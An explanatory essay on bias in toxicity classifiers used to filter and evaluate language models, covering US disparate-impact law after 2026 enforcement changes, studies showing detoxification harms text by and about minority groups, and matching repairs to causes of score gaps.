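In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, which it had used in consumer and credit cases. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the credit law. The FTC's Andrew Ferguson said disparate-impact liability "pushes businesses to make race-based decisions" to protect themselves, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. For example, a developer could lower the scores of all text that mentions Black people, including insults, just to make the numbers match. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, said in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit law.

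These changes limit what federal agencies will pursue, but they don't repeal federal or state laws. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law. Private lawsuits also continue. Hill (2026), in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, reports that a judge refused to dismiss a case alleging that the software company Workday's hiring tools discriminate against minority applicants.

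Traditionally, employees who bring a disparate-impact claim must first show that a specific practice caused a statistical disparity. The employer can reply that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, and the employees can then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Each side could use the kinds of evidence researchers collect about classifiers. Swapping only the group's name in a text can show that the name caused a lower score, and retraining the classifier can show that an equally accurate alternative was available.

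Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that Justice Department lawyers now think the law should forbid only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An intent test is hard to apply to learned associations. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not just in spite of it. A company that knew its tool penalised gay applicants and kept it to save money might escape liability, although most people would blame it.

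Courts also use effects as evidence of intent. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the justices agreed in October to consider whether people who say a race-neutral policy targets them must prove disproportionate harm. Their answer could affect how much weight courts give score gaps in a case about deliberate discrimination.

### A harm that needs no attitude

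Some harms can build up through several technical steps even if no one dislikes the group. Hartmann and colleagues describe one that begins when developers use Perspective to filter a language model's training text, as Google and DeepMind have both reported doing. Because Perspective wrongly flags African American English and writing about LGBT people more often than other text, the filter removes too much of both. Researchers then use Perspective again to grade the finished model.

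An invented example shows how the second step can hide the damage done by the first. Suppose a model produces only harmless text, 10% of it about gay people. The grading tool wrongly flags 20% of that text and 5% of everything else. After filtering, the model writes about gay people half as often:

- Before filtering: 10% × 0.20 + 90% × 0.05 = 6.5% flagged
- After filtering: 5% × 0.20 + 95% × 0.05 = 5.75% flagged

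The filtered model seems less toxic, although neither version wrote anything toxic. Its developers would see an improvement, but gay users would find that it produces less text about them.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured a similar loss in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They used four methods to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce less toxic text, all of which relied on comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or harmless. One method, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote, multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, so the model became much worse at predicting the second kind.

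Before treatment to reduce toxicity, the models' perplexity was about three times as high for tweets in African American English as for equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With another method at a very strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also judged the models' writing. The treated models produced less toxic text but wrote worse, especially when continuing a tweet in African American English. They often changed the subject.

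Xu and colleagues altered an existing model and did not filter its original training text, so their results don't measure how much damage filtering does. They may also underestimate the loss, because they used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from their test of identity mentions, which would also have removed any harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged. Hartmann and colleagues infer the cycle from how developers and researchers used Perspective, and have not measured its size.

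A developer can break the cycle by evaluating the model with something other than the tool that filtered its training text. They could use human ratings or measure how well the model predicts harmless writing by and about each group.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The same gap in scores can need quite different repairs:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults outnumber harmless uses of a group's name | The labels are correct, but the counts are lopsided | Add harmless text that uses the name | Other causes remain |
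| Annotators misjudge a group's language | Better-informed annotators give different labels | Revise the instructions and relabel | Costs more, and informed people may still disagree |
| The policy treats groups unequally | Verdicts follow the written rule | Change the rule | The model may misread the new one |
| The threshold gives too little weight to false positives | Scores rank comments well, but too many harmless ones fall above the threshold | Raise the threshold | The tool misses more abuse |
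| The text lacks information that the decision needs | People change their verdict when they learn the context | Send the comment to a human reviewer | Slow, and reviewers have biases too |

A repair can also target the wrong category of content. Proebsting and colleagues found that tools tended to flag harmless texts about disability as self-harm, and harmless texts about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. Raising the threshold for hate might reduce the wrong flags on texts about religion, but it would not help a disabled writer whose story was flagged for self-harm.

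Developers don't always need to know where an association came from to reduce its effect. The penalty that Kennedy and colleagues added during training reduces the influence of a group's name whether the association came from insults or from prejudiced labels. But the penalty only addresses names, so it would not help people who get bad scores for the way they write.

A plausible but mistaken diagnosis of bias can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless tweets in African American English, and annotators have labelled 300 of them (30%) toxic, compared with 10% of the whole collection. The developer sees only these counts and assumes that the sample contains too many insults. To balance it, the developer collects another 2,000 harmless tweets in the dialect and sends them to the same annotators. They label 600 of these toxic, so the total is 900 out of 3,000, which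 is still 30%.

Replacing racist annotators might not be enough either. Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of racist beliefs tended to rate inoffensive posts in African American English as more racist, but the link was weak. Xu and colleagues say annotators often misjudge the dialect because they don't know it. If so, their replacements would make many of the same mistakes.

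A better repair is to tell annotators about the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sap and others in which annotators told this were significantly less likely to label such tweets offensive. If it cut the invented figure from 300 toxic labels to 100, the original 1,000 tweets would match the rest of the collection, and the developer wouldn't need any more. Telling annotators about dialect would change very little for the insults in Wikipedia's comments, where the toxic labels were mostly right.
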